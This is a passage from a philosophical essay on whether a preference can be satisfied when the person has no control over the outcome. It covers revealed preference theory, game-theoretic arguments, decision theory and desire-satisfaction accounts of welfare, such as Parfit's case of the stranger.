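# Preference satisfaction without control: can a preference be met when the person has no hand in how it is met?

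## What it is to have a preference and to have it satisfied

A preference is a person's evaluation of one thing as better than another. Economists explain choices by preferences, and some moral philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. Yet much of what people prefer is beyond their control. Someone may prefer that one candidate win a foreign election, that a grown child move closer to home, or that a storm turn back out to sea. Can such a preference be satisfied when the person has no part in bringing the outcome about? If so, does the person lack anything that they would have had by bringing it about themselves? Answering these questions first requires clarifying "satisfied" and "control", because both words have more than one use.

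### The parts of the definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y".

An evaluation concerns value, usually in connection with what someone should do or should have done. It differs from a belief, such as the belief that the storm will miss the coast, which someone can hold without caring where the storm goes. An evaluation is subjective in the sense that it belongs to a person or a group. "Rosa prefers that the storm miss the coast" is a claim about Rosa, while "It would be better if the storm missed the coast" can be a claim about what is simply better. Calling Rosa's evaluation subjective does not imply that it is a whim. A preference is comparative because it ranks two things, whereas "good" or "desired" applies to one thing alone. As the philosopher Daniel Hausman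 points out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, "Mary prefers to go dancing" is short for saying that she prefers dancing to something else.

Hausman, who defends this definition against economists who would reduce preference to choice, adds that preferences in economics are "total", meaning that they rank things in light of everything the person considers relevant. In ordinary speech, people might say that Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. An economist would say that she preferred to stay at home, since her promise is one of the considerations that determined her ranking.

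A total preference need not be selfish. In another of Hausman's cases, parents choosing shoes for a seven-year-old consider which pair is best for the child. So the definition alone doesn't settle whether satisfying a preference benefits the person who holds it.

### Why philosophers compare propositions

Economists commonly treat the things people rank as bundles of goods. The Stanford entry describes an awkward ambiguity in this approach. Someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat the house, build a shelter or make a sculpture, since she cares about the goods only as a means to a result. Economists have tried to repair the approach by adding a function that describes what a household produces from its goods, but such functions are very hard to determine. Most philosophers therefore treat preferences as comparisons between propositions,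 which are claims that can be true or false, such as that the house is warm tonight.

A proposition can contain as much detail as the person cares about. Hausman has no preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer without more detail. He needs to know whether it is seven in the morning with cereal or a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. A proposition can also describe something the person cannot choose. Hausman's character Marty, for example, may have preferred that Hillary Clinton be elected president in 2008, that Apple's stock double in value, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains preferring A to B, roughly, as taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy, and a person can find one hurricane path more desirable than another without being able to choose either.

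A preference between two propositions can be ambiguous because both can be true. Someone who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well. If she already has a dog, she may mean that she would rather not add a cat. Logicians sometimes adopt a rule that fixes the first meaning by equating A ≻ B ("A is preferred to B") with (A and not B) ≻ (B and not A). The rule does not fit every use of "prefer", and the encyclopedia lists it in a group of principles, some of which are controversial. It is still useful here because it specifies which two situations the person is comparing, and we need to know that to tell whether she got the one she preferred.

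### Satisfied preferences and satisfied people

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, gives the standard account of preference satisfaction, on which a person's preference that p is satisfied if and only if p. The person need not know that p or feel anything, so this sense of "satisfied" differs from the one that describes a feeling, as when a person is satisfied after a meal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares desire with belief. A belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person desires it to be. Feeling satisfied does not satisfy a desire, just as feeling sure of a belief does not make it true.

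Having a preference satisfied is different from feeling satisfied, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a woman prefers that the park near her old house stay open, and then moves abroad. If the park stays open but she never hears about it, her preference is satisfied and she feels nothing. If the park closes but a friend mistakenly tells her it is open, she feels pleased even though her preference is not satisfied. The economists' word "utility" can lead people to confuse the two. When a utility function gives A a higher number than B, it means that the person ranks A above B, not that A would make her feel more content.

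The formula "satisfied if and only if p" mentions one proposition, though, and a preference compares two. Zinke concedes in a footnote that this makes talk of satisfied preferences a bit awkward, but she uses both forms freely because her argument does not depend on the difference. The difference matters more for people who cannot choose the outcome, because they may get neither of the outcomes they compared. On the natural extension of the formula, a preference for A over B is satisfied when A obtains and B does not, and frustrated when B obtains and A does not. If a third outcome, C, obtains instead of either, the preference is neither satisfied nor frustrated.

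Suppose a resident would prefer a piece of land to stay a park rather than become a car park, and the council builds a school there instead. Her preference for the park over the car park implies nothing about the school, so she needs further preferences to judge the result. If she ranks the school between the other two, the result frustrates her preference for the park over the school and satisfies her preference for the school over the car park, but it neither satisfies nor frustrates her original preference. If she has never compared the school with anything, she has no preference for the result to satisfy or frustrate.

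People do speak of preferences being satisfied to a greater or lesser degree, and comparing just two outcomes is not enough to account for this. *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction* (Rossi 2011) describes what it calls the standard view, that the degree to which a person's preferences are satisfied is just the degree to which she prefers what happened to the other prospects she ranks. Rossi rejects that view, arguing that it violates a fundamental intuition about degrees of satisfaction. The dispute does not affect the simple case, in which the park either stays open or closes and there is no third outcome to rank.

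Grant and Phillips-Brown make a more direct challenge in *Getting What You Want*, where they deny that a person who wants p must have a desire that is satisfied whenever p is true. Millie wants to drink milk, but she has no desire that drinking spoiled milk would satisfy. Her desire is what they call "ways-specific", meaning that only some ways of drinking milk would satisfy it. They do not base this claim on intuitions about when people get what they want, which they regard as contested.

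One could answer that Millie's real desire is to drink fresh milk, and that this desire is satisfied exactly when its content is true. This answer keeps the standard account but concedes that a person's words may leave out part of what she wants. Either way, someone who says "I want the park to stay open" may not have got what she wanted if it stays open as an unlit rubbish tip. She may also have wanted the neighbourhood to save the park, in which case a rescue by a distant ministry would not satisfy her preference. So to say that an outcome satisfies a preference however it came about, we have to know that the preference covers every way of reaching that outcome. Only some preferences do. A preference about how an outcome comes about, such as a preference to decide it oneself, is a process preference.

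### Wishing and choosing

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates wish from choice partly because people can wish for things they cannot bring about, but choose only what they think they could bring about themselves. A person can wish for the impossible, such as immortality, but anyone who claimed to choose it would seem silly. A person can also wish for something possible that no effort of his own could produce, such as a particular actor or athlete winning a competition.

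Aristotle also says that we wish for ends and choose the means to them. We wish to be healthy, for example, and choose the acts that will make us healthy. Choice involves deliberation, and we deliberate only about what is in our power. People do not deliberate about droughts or about finding treasure, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. Aristotle concludes that choice is deliberate desire of things in our own power.

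Preference in the modern sense combines features of what Aristotle calls wish and choice. It ranges as widely as wish, which can be for outcomes we cannot affect, but it also involves comparison, which Aristotle associates with choice. He remarks that the word for choice suggests something taken before other things. The example of the spectator shows why preference needs both features. In wishing that one athlete win, he prefers her victory to her rivals', though he can do nothing about the result. If she wins, he gets what he wished for without having chosen it.

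Aristotle also saw that there is no sharp limit to what is in a person's power. He counts what our friends can bring about as "in a sense" possible for us, because the moving principle is in ourselves. For example, a man who asks his friend to fetch a doctor initiates the fetching, although the friend carries it out.

### Three things called control

The friend and the doctor pull apart several things that the word "control" tends to run together.

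A person can decide whether something happens without deciding how. A patient who consents to an operation decides that it will go ahead but leaves the technique to the surgeon.

A person may get to decide how something happens but not whether it happens. Someone who owes a tax has no say over whether to pay, but may be free to pay all at once or in instalments.

A person's preference can also affect an outcome through other people who make the decision. Suppose a host knows that one guest dislikes fish and cooks something else. The guest didn't ask for this and may not know that the menu changed, but the host would have served fish if he had loved it. The guest influenced the dinner but did not control it, if control means being able to settle an outcome by one's own choice. The test for this kind of influence is whether the outcome would change if the person had the opposite preference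 and everything that does not depend on that preference stayed the same.

Each can occur without the others. Someone who says that people need control over their lives could mean any of the three, and evidence that people value one is weak evidence that they value the others.

### A park and five ways it stays open

For example, a resident prefers that a park stay open rather than close, and it does stay open. Her preference covers every way that could happen. If she also cares who decides, that is a separate preference. The park could stay open in at least five ways.

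1. She decides it. The land is hers, she keeps it open, and she arranges the upkeep herself.
2. She instructs others, who choose the means. She tells a trust that the park must stay open, and the trustees work out whether to pay for it by donations or by renting out the café.
3. Officials find out what she wants and follow it. The decision is theirs, and they would have closed the park if she had wanted it closed.
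4. Officials happen to agree with her. They have never heard of her, and keep the park because it drains floodwater.
5. Someone changes her preference to fit what was going to happen. She had wanted the park closed and housing built on the land. The council had already settled on keeping the park, and a publicity campaign brings her round.

In all five cases, she ends up preferring the park open to closed, and it is open, so that preference is satisfied. The three kinds of control divide the cases as follows.

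| Route | Does she settle whether? | Does she settle how? | Does her preference make a difference through others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides | Yes | Yes | No, she acts herself |
| She instructs others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Officials follow her preference | No | No | Yes |
| Officials happen to agree | No | No | No |
| Someone changes her preference | No | No | No |

A resident wants the park open, and it is open, and she is content. The officials may be following her preference, or they may merely agree with her. These cases differ in what the officials would have done had she wanted the park closed. Since she never did, a visitor at the gate could not tell which case it was, and the resident might not be able to either.

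The bottom two rows match in every column, and yet few people would call the cases alike. When officials happen to agree with her, her preference and their decision have nothing to do with each other. When the campaign brings her round, her preference depends on their decision. Zinke's paper is about this possibility. One can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it, or one can change the preference to fit the world, and a theory on which only the amount of satisfaction counts has no reason to favour either. (The resident's old preference for housing is never satisfied, of course. It just goes away.)

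Zinke thinks that changing someone's preference is sometimes right. In her example, a teenager named Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't fix, and a parent might do well to interest her in painting. If Ann also wants nobody to tamper with her ambitions, Zinke says the parent should change that wish first.

But this reasoning has no obvious limit. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and makes its user want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the user wants it to be even. The machine maximizes satisfaction, which implies that everyone should plug in, and Zinke finds this counterintuitive. She considers blocking the result with a rule that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only where satisfying them is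 impossible. But the rule's appeal seems to lie in autonomy, or in people shaping their own preferences, and she sees no natural place for either in a view that values satisfaction alone.

The number of satisfied preferences about whether the park stays open is likewise the same however those preferences come to be satisfied. An objection to the publicity campaign must therefore rest on something the count omits, and so must the feeling that a resident who decides has something that a resident who is merely agreed with lacks. It remains an open question what that is and whether it matters to the resident or only to people looking on.

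## Choice theory on preferences for what cannot be chosen

If a preference is an evaluation, the resident who wants the park open has one even if she has no say over it. But a long tradition in economics ties preference to choice. On its strictest reading, a person who never chooses between two things has no preference between them. Keeping the park open would then satisfy no preference of hers, and the question of whether a preference can be satisfied without control would not arise. Economists call this view revealed preference theory, and the arguments for it are stronger than its conclusion about the park suggests.

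### Why tie preference to choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Economists had been explaining what people buy by the utility they get from it, but most thought that utility could not be measured. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, writes that Samuelson therefore thought economics had shaky empirical foundations. His definition relied instead on what people buy, which anyone can record.

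Samuelson's method starts from the inference that if Mimi takes x when she could have had y, she likes x at least as well as y. A single purchase is weak evidence of a preference, so he added a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. In Hausman's simple form, from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, it requires that if Mimi ever chooses x from a set that also contains y, she never chooses only y from any set containing both. She breaks the rule if she picks pears from a stall selling pears and apples, and then picks only apples from a stall selling pears, apples and plums.

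If a person's choices from every set of options obey the axiom, one can construct a ranking from them in which the person always chooses whatever ranks highest among the available options. The ranking is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, and transitive: if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that stronger conditions on choice imply everything about demand that the older theory of preference did, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of observed choices. Economists now use such functions to predict what people will choose from sets of options they have not yet been observed facing.

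This mathematics doesn't imply that a preference is a pattern of choices. Beck separates the research programme from two claims: that economists should use only choices as evidence, and that preferences in economics are nothing more than patterns in choices. Only the second claim would mean that the resident has no preference.

Revealed preference theory still has defenders. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms, and that standard economics does not address mental processes. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives a more careful version in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She thinks that when an economist says someone prefers a to b, this means only that the person does or would choose a over b from some specified set of options. Economists who follow her can leave the causes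 of choice to psychologists and neuroscientists. Their models can still hold if a psychological theory of decision-making turns out to be wrong, and they apply to people who decide in quite different ways.

Thoma also argues that an economist's "preferences" are not the desires of everyday psychology and are better read as summaries of choice. A woman might drink coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist must distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and do the same for every other circumstance that would change her choice. Hardly anyone has such a detailed ranking in mind. Hausman replies that choices are no more detailed, since we observe only coffee one day and tea the next, and that the detailed ranking is an idealization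 on either reading.

The view is also more modest than it sounds. Beck points out that an economist who holds it can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean what anyone else would mean. She denies only that the word refers to a state of mind in an economic model. A critic therefore has to show that economists themselves rely on preferences that no choice expresses, since the view is compatible with the resident obviously caring about the park.

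### Outcomes a player cannot choose between

In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, Hausman (2011) accepts what economists do but argues that Gul and Pesendorfer misdescribe it. In practice, he says, economists treat preferences as subjective states that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. He therefore defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations.

His best argument comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a game with two players and two stages, player 1 can either take an outcome worth 1 to her, which ends the game, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 then picks one of two outcomes, which are worth 3 and 0 to player 1.

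Player 1 should pass if she is sure that player 2 will pick the outcome worth 3, and take the 1 if she is sure that player 2 will pick the outcome worth 0. Suppose she is unsure, and the numbers measure how strongly she prefers each outcome as well as the order in which she ranks them. If she gives the better outcome probability p, passing is worth 3p to her, so she should pass when p is greater than one third. This calculation relies on her preferring the outcome worth 3 to the outcome worth 0, although only player 2 can choose between them. If we say she can't have that preference because she never makes the choice, we can no longer work out what she should do.

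Hausman makes the point with Darcy's first proposal to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy can propose or keep quiet. If he proposes, Elizabeth can accept, which is the best outcome for him, or refuse, which is the worst. Anyone predicting whether he will propose needs to know that he prefers acceptance to refusal, even though he cannot choose between them.

A defender of revealed preference has an answer to the small game. If player 1 passes when she is certain that player 2 will be generous, she shows that she ranks 3 above 1. If she takes when she is certain that player 2 will not be, she shows that she ranks 1 above 0. Transitivity then implies that she ranks 3 above 0, so this ranking follows from two that her choices reveal, given her beliefs.

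*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant 2008) describes a game for which that answer fails. Two people each pick a or b. Both prefer matching on a to matching on b, and prefer either to not matching. When the other person picks a, player 1's choice can show that she prefers matching on a to not matching, and likewise for b. But her choices can't show that she prefers matching on a to matching on b, because she can't switch between those outcomes unless the other person also changes their pick.

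Some numbers show how much her choices leave out. Here are two sets of payoffs for player 1.

| | Other picks a | Other picks b |
|---|---|---|
| **First version:** she picks a | 3 | 0 |
| **First version:** she picks b | 0 | 2 |
| **Second version:** she picks a | 3 | 5 |
| **Second version:** she picks b | 0 | 7 |

The second version adds 5 to her utility from each outcome in which the other person picks b. In both versions, she does better to pick a whenever she thinks the probability that the other person will pick a is above 0.4, so any given belief leads her to the same choice in both. Yet in the first version she would rather they both picked a than both picked b (3 against 2), and in the second she would rather they both picked b (7 against 3). The extra 5 represents how much she cares about what the other person does, and it can't be detected from her own choices.

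Economists can't ignore such preferences, because they want to call matching on *a* the better result for both players. Rubinstein and Salant note that this judgement depends on a ranking that neither player's choices reveal.

In *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, Lehtinen (2013) objects to a different part of Hausman's account, the claim that preferences and beliefs determine what players choose. Lehtinen replies that a theorist also needs a solution concept, a rule for deciding which combinations of players' choices to expect. But he agrees that a game is incompletely specified until the payoffs include everything that could motivate the players. Payoffs for outcomes that a player cannot choose between are part of that specification.

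We also need such preferences outside games. Hausman's character Marty could not choose the winner of an election, the price of Apple's stock or the path of a hurricane. But Hausman says that to explain how people vote, we have to cite their preferences about who wins, even though no individual voter chooses the winner. He also recalls that shares in private prisons, which Hillary Clinton had proposed to shut down, rose sharply when Donald Trump was elected. The explanation is that investors preferred higher returns, which they could not simply choose, and believed that Trump's victory would bring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that people have real preferences over the outcomes of a lottery, although they cannot choose between those outcomes.

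Marty's preference about the hurricane is a harder case, because it may never explain anything he does. An economist could leave it out of every model and lose nothing. But once economists accept that people rank outcomes they can't choose between, it would be arbitrary to deny that Marty ranks these two outcomes.

### What a person would choose if she could

The obvious repair is to count hypothetical choices too. The economist Ken Binmore has defended this version, on which "Jessica prefers tea to coffee" means that she would never take the coffee when she could have the tea. Marty's preference about the hurricane is then what he would do if he could steer it. Thoma's definition also allows this, since it covers what a person "would" choose.

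Hausman replies that appealing to hypothetical choices gives up the reason for bringing in choice, which is that choices can be observed. Nobody can observe how King Charles would choose if it were up to him whether the United States stays in NATO. We could only predict his choice, with no better evidence than we would have for a claim about what he prefers. We would also need to know his beliefs. If he had a device with a blue button that keeps the country in and a red one that takes it out, we couldn't say which he would press without knowing what he thinks the buttons do. He might also press neither because he thinks a foreign king has no business deciding, while still strongly hoping that the country stays.

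Beliefs also make it harder to infer preferences from actual choices. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is alive and he could elope with her, so inferring his preferences from his choice alone would imply that he prefers death to eloping. Thoma accepts that economists must take some account of beliefs, and she includes them in the description of the options. Romeo believed that eloping was impossible, so it was not among the options he chose from. Her rule is to describe options consistently with what the person believes about them, and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the person's choice. She thinks economists can follow this rule without taking a view on what motivates people.

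Beck doubts that economists can do without information about what motivates a person. A person believes countless things about each of her options, and the rule keeps only the features that would affect her choice. The straightforward explanation is that these features affect her choice because she cares about them. An economist who applies the rule therefore still has to find out what motivates her, even if he calls that information something else.

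The hypothetical version has a further problem that better evidence would not solve, which is that giving someone a choice can change the options themselves. The encyclopedia describes a visitor who is happy to stay at a friend's house for tea, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. Staying for tea is a different option once cocaine is also on offer. In other cases, the person's own power to decide changes the option.

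Suppose a man has wronged his sister and wants her to forgive him freely, and he has a switch that would make her forgive him. If he uses it, she forgives him because he threw the switch, which isn't what he wanted. He might well leave it alone, and it would be absurd to conclude that he would rather she didn't forgive him, because he can have the forgiveness he wants only if it isn't up to him.

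Suppose an innocent defendant would most like to be acquitted by an honest jury, then convicted by an honest jury, and least of all acquitted by a jury he has bribed. He is offered the chance to bribe the jury, but he refuses and goes to trial, even though he expects to be convicted. If we describe his options only as "acquittal" and "conviction", he seems to prefer conviction. Under Thoma's rule, the description must also include the bribe, because it affects his choice, so the option he rejected was acquittal by bribery. But his preference for an honest acquittal over an honest conviction still corresponds to no choice he could make, because a verdict he chose would not be an honest one.

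Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. A person commits it by defining how something is in terms of how it would be under some condition, when that condition would change the thing.

A defender can do better by pointing to choices under risk. The defendant can't choose the verdict, but he can pay for a better lawyer, who might raise the probability of an honest acquittal from 50 to 70 per cent. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, a person's choices between such gambles show how they rank the prizes. Paying for the lawyer is good evidence that the defendant wants to be acquitted, even though he has no power over the jury.

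The payment is only evidence of the defendant's preference, however, because we infer the preference from the payment together with his belief that the lawyer will help. And sometimes he has no gamble to take. Once the jury has sealed its verdict in an envelope, he can do nothing more to change his chances, but he still prefers acquittal. We could ask him, and the encyclopedia notes that we can treat his answer either as more behaviour or as a report on his own mind. The same holds when a survey asks people what they would pay for something.

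Hypothetical choices correctly identify many preferences. If Marty doesn't care whether anyone steers the hurricane, where he would steer it is a fair guide to where he prefers it to go. This method fails when a person also has a process preference, especially when he wants a process in which he does not decide.

### How much thought a preference takes

Some critics of Hausman's definition agree with him that preference shouldn't be reduced to choice. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference and that Hausman gives them the wrong one. Ranking options in light of everything relevant would require people to weigh an enormous number of considerations, and Angner thinks cognitive science has shown that they don't. He adds that the economists who built the post-war theory deliberately treated preferences as primitives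 and refused to explain where they came from.

Hausman accepts that some of his wording invited this reading, but he rejects it. He thinks a total ranking leaves out nothing the person finds relevant, though she may have considered very little and parts of her ranking may rest on a whim. He also thinks the post-war economists were wrong about their own practice. On his account a casual ranking is enough for a preference, which matters when the preference is about something distant. Few people have weighed up a foreign election with any care, so if a preference required careful weighing, most people would have no preference about who wins.

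Hausman concedes more to the philosopher Francesco Guala, who argues that preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, rather than patterns of behaviour or mental states. On Guala's account, various kinds of mechanism can underlie these dispositions, so committees, animals and robots can have preferences. Hausman finds the argument compelling. He concedes that a mentalist view, on which preferences are states of mind, covers only human preferences and is in this respect less general than a view that identifies preference with choice.

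The concession doesn't affect the resident, who has a mind, but it leaves a puzzle about groups. A town council with no power over the national railway may pass a resolution that it would prefer a branch line to stay open. If the council's preference is a disposition to choose, the resolution is at best weak evidence of what the council would do with that power, and there may be no fact about that. If a preference has to be a state of mind, the council has none, though its members do.

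Mentalists and their opponents also disagree about explanation. Economists often say that people chose something because they preferred it, but if the preference simply is the pattern of choices, this explanation seems circular. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences are real phenomena even though, like electrons, they cannot be observed directly. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that explanations need not cite causes and can instead bring many different facts under a few common patterns. Even if she is right, the argument from games still holds, because rankings that are missing from players' choices are also missing from the patterns in those choices.

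### Ranking acts and ranking propositions

The two best-known theories of decision under uncertainty differ over what a person ranks. In Leonard Savage's theory, published in 1954, a person ranks acts. The world can be in various states, which the person doesn't control, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. A householder who boards up her windows gets one consequence if a storm hits and another if it misses. She values the act at the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s, where P(s) is the probability she gives to state s, f(s) is the act's consequence in that state, and u measures how much she values that consequence.

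In Savage's theory, a storm's path is a state, and a homeowner has no preferences between states as such. She ranks consequences only by ranking acts. She prefers an undamaged house to a flooded one if she prefers an act that leaves the house undamaged in every state to an act that leaves it flooded in every state. Nobody can perform an act that keeps a house undamaged whatever the storm does. Savage can represent her preferences about things she cannot choose, but he does so by having her rank impossible acts.

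Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory does not require impossible acts. A person ranks propositions, and an act is a proposition that she can make true, so "I board up the windows" and "the storm misses the coast" belong to the same ranking. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Suppose a householder thinks that if the storm hits, there is a 0.9 probability of minor damage, with a desirability of −2, and a 0.1 probability of losing the house, with a desirability of −50. The desirability of the storm hitting is then (0.9 × −2) + (0.1 × −50), or −6.8. If the storm missing has a desirability of 0, she prefers that it miss, and this preference does not depend on what she would do if she could steer the storm.

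Desirability in Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be. A well-known problem is that good news can be a bad reason for acting. People who stay away from the doctor are on average healthier than people who go, so learning that one will stay away may be good news about one's health, but staying away doesn't make anyone healthier. Causal decision theorists therefore judge an act by what it would bring about. They object to using desirability as a guide to action, but that objection gives no reason to deny that the householder ranks the storm's paths, since she isn't choosing between them.

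A person can have a preference about something she will never control, and the preference can be satisfied. Even Thoma need not deny this if "preference" has its everyday sense. It is less clear how anyone else could know of a preference that no choice reveals. Choice theory also doesn't establish whether satisfying such a preference does the person any good. Rubinstein and Salant take a person's mental preferences to reflect her well-being, while Hausman, according to Lehtinen, thinks they are at most evidence of it. In one of Hausman's examples, Abigail prefers that the Republicans regain a majority in the Senate, though she rightly believes that this will not affect her interests. If they regain it, her preference is satisfied, but choice theory doesn't imply that her life has gone any better.

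## Thought experiments on welfare without one's own doing

Suppose the Republicans win back the Senate, as Hausman's Abigail hoped. Many philosophers think that getting what we want is good for us in itself, and some think that nothing else is. If they are right, Abigail benefits from an election that she did not decide and that did not change her income, health or friendships. Philosophers have tested this idea mainly on invented cases, because in these they can vary only whether something distant that a person wants happens, and keep the rest of the person's life the same.

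### The theory and its appeal

Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the simplest form of the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare: it is good in itself for people to get what they want, and bad in itself for them not to get it. Here "in itself" means apart from later effects. If a man craves a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know he is allergic to it, the theory implies that getting the pie is good in itself for him, but eating it is bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate many of his other desires.

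Writers on welfare usually say "desire" where economists say "preference". The choice of word matters little here, since someone who wants a stranger to recover prefers that the stranger recover rather than not.

Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends an exact and deliberately unrestricted version. Every satisfied desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated desire is bad in itself for her. A satisfied desire adds as much value as the desire is intense, and a frustrated one subtracts as much. The value of a life for the person living it is the sum:

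W = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

In the sum Σ dᵢsᵢ, dᵢ is the intensity of a desire, and sᵢ is +1 if the desire is satisfied and −1 if it is not. Suppose a woman wants her daughter to pass an exam (intensity 8), her team to win (5) and the weekend to stay dry (3). The daughter passes, the team wins and it rains, so these desires contribute 8 + 5 − 3 = 10. She caused none of these outcomes, and the formula has no term for who or what did.

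Most preference-satisfaction theorists count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. In an example of Heathwood's, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. She cancels the trip, the snow falls anyway, and it does her no good. Similarly, if Abigail wanted a Republican Senate only to get lower taxes, and her taxes stayed the same, the result would do her no good. But Hausman's Abigail already knows that the result won't affect her, so she doesn't want it as a means to a benefit for herself.

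Part of desire theory's appeal is that it seems odd to say that someone benefits from things she will never care about. The theory also explains why pleasant experiences don't seem to be enough. Lukas borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's case of a businessman who believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all pretending. He enjoys his life, yet most people think it is going badly for him. A desire theorist can point out that he wanted love and respect and has neither.

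A theory of welfare that counts more than a person's experiences in this way also counts things that seem to have nothing to do with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people think that satisfying just any preference constitutes well-being.

### The stranger and the Senate

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known reason for doubt. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. On the unrestricted theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

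Lukas makes the case harder for his own theory by supposing that the desire is mild and that Parfit soon forgets it and dies before the recovery. He adds some desires of his own, including one that the number of atoms in the universe be prime and another that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue. On his theory, it is good for him if Napoleon's favourite colour was blue.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan objects that a benefit to a person must change the person. For Kagan, a person is a body and a mind, and the stranger's recovery changes neither in Parfit. Lukas answers that welfare is about how good a life is, and that a life includes more than a body and a mind. Lukas's being in St. Louis is part of his life, though not of his body, and a thorough biographer would mention it. A biographer should also mention what he wanted and whether he got it. This answer shows that the theory is coherent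 but does less to make it believable, since no biographer would try to find out whether the number of atoms was prime.

Lukas thinks we should accept that Parfit benefits, and he tries to explain why it seems otherwise. A person has perhaps millions or billions of desires over a lifetime, many of them intense. On Lukas's formula, satisfying one mild wish about a stranger hardly changes the total, so people might easily mistake the tiny benefit for none.

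If the benefit were hard to see only because the desire is weak, a stronger desire should make it visible. Suppose Parfit thinks about the stranger every day for ten years and wants his recovery more than anything else. Some readers will now feel that the recovery is good for Parfit, while others will feel only that his hopes were generous and that only the stranger benefited.

Abigail's case differs from Parfit's because she hears the result. Hausman stipulates that the result won't affect her interests, but a desire theorist can't accept this, because on the desire theory a result she wants for its own sake is to that extent in her interest. So the example can't refute the theory without further argument. It does suggest that "I prefer it" and "it is better for me" are separate judgements, since Abigail can make the first and deny the second without contradicting herself.

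In another version of the example, a Democratic Senate would be better for Abigail. Desire theorists can account for this because, as Heathwood points out, the outcome a person most prefers can contain less satisfaction for her than some other outcome. Suppose Abigail wants a Republican majority with an intensity of 6, but only a Democratic Senate would keep paying for her medicine. Without the medicine she will have twenty days of pain, and on each of them she will want with an intensity of 1 to be free of it. A Republican win then gives her 6 − 20 = −14, and a Democratic win gives her −6 + 20 = 14. So even on a desire theory, she can prefer the Republicans on principle and still be worse off when they win.

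### Finding out

Since Parfit never learns that the stranger recovered, one response is to count a satisfied desire as a benefit only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a theory of this kind, on which well-being is a whole that has value only when its parts are combined in the right way. The awareness requirement rules out a benefit in the original stranger case and in the case of Napoleon's favourite colour. Abigail still benefits, because she can read the result in the newspaper. Heathwood finds it more plausible that Parfit benefits if he learns of the recovery.

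The usual objection to the awareness view is that what we don't know can hurt us. Some people think a wife's secret affair harms her husband even if he never finds out and it never affects anything else he cares about. Lukas makes the same point with the case of the deceived businessman. He argues that a man who can't tell real love from a perfect imitation is never aware of having the real thing, so on the awareness view, real love would do him no good either.

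Lukas's argument relies on too strict a standard for awareness. A man whose family does love him can know that they do, even if good enough actors would have fooled him. He is aware of a satisfied desire and the deceived man is not, so the deceived man is worse off than he would be with a loving family. Still, the awareness view can count the deception only as depriving him of a benefit, not as a frustrated desire that is bad for him in itself.

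The awareness view does worse with people who have no belief about whether their preference has been met. Suppose a father loses touch with his son in a war and never learns whether the son survived. On this view, the father's life goes equally well whether his son died that week or lived to ninety.

Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, doubts that requiring awareness solves even the case of the stranger, which it was meant to solve. Suppose Parfit still wants the stranger to recover and learns of the recovery the day it happens. Barrett still doesn't think the recovery makes him better off just because he wanted it. Parfit would presumably be glad, and on many theories gladness is good for a person, but he would be equally glad if the news were false.

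Whatever its merits, the awareness requirement asks nothing of a person except that she find out. Abigail can meet it by watching television.

### Desires about one's own life

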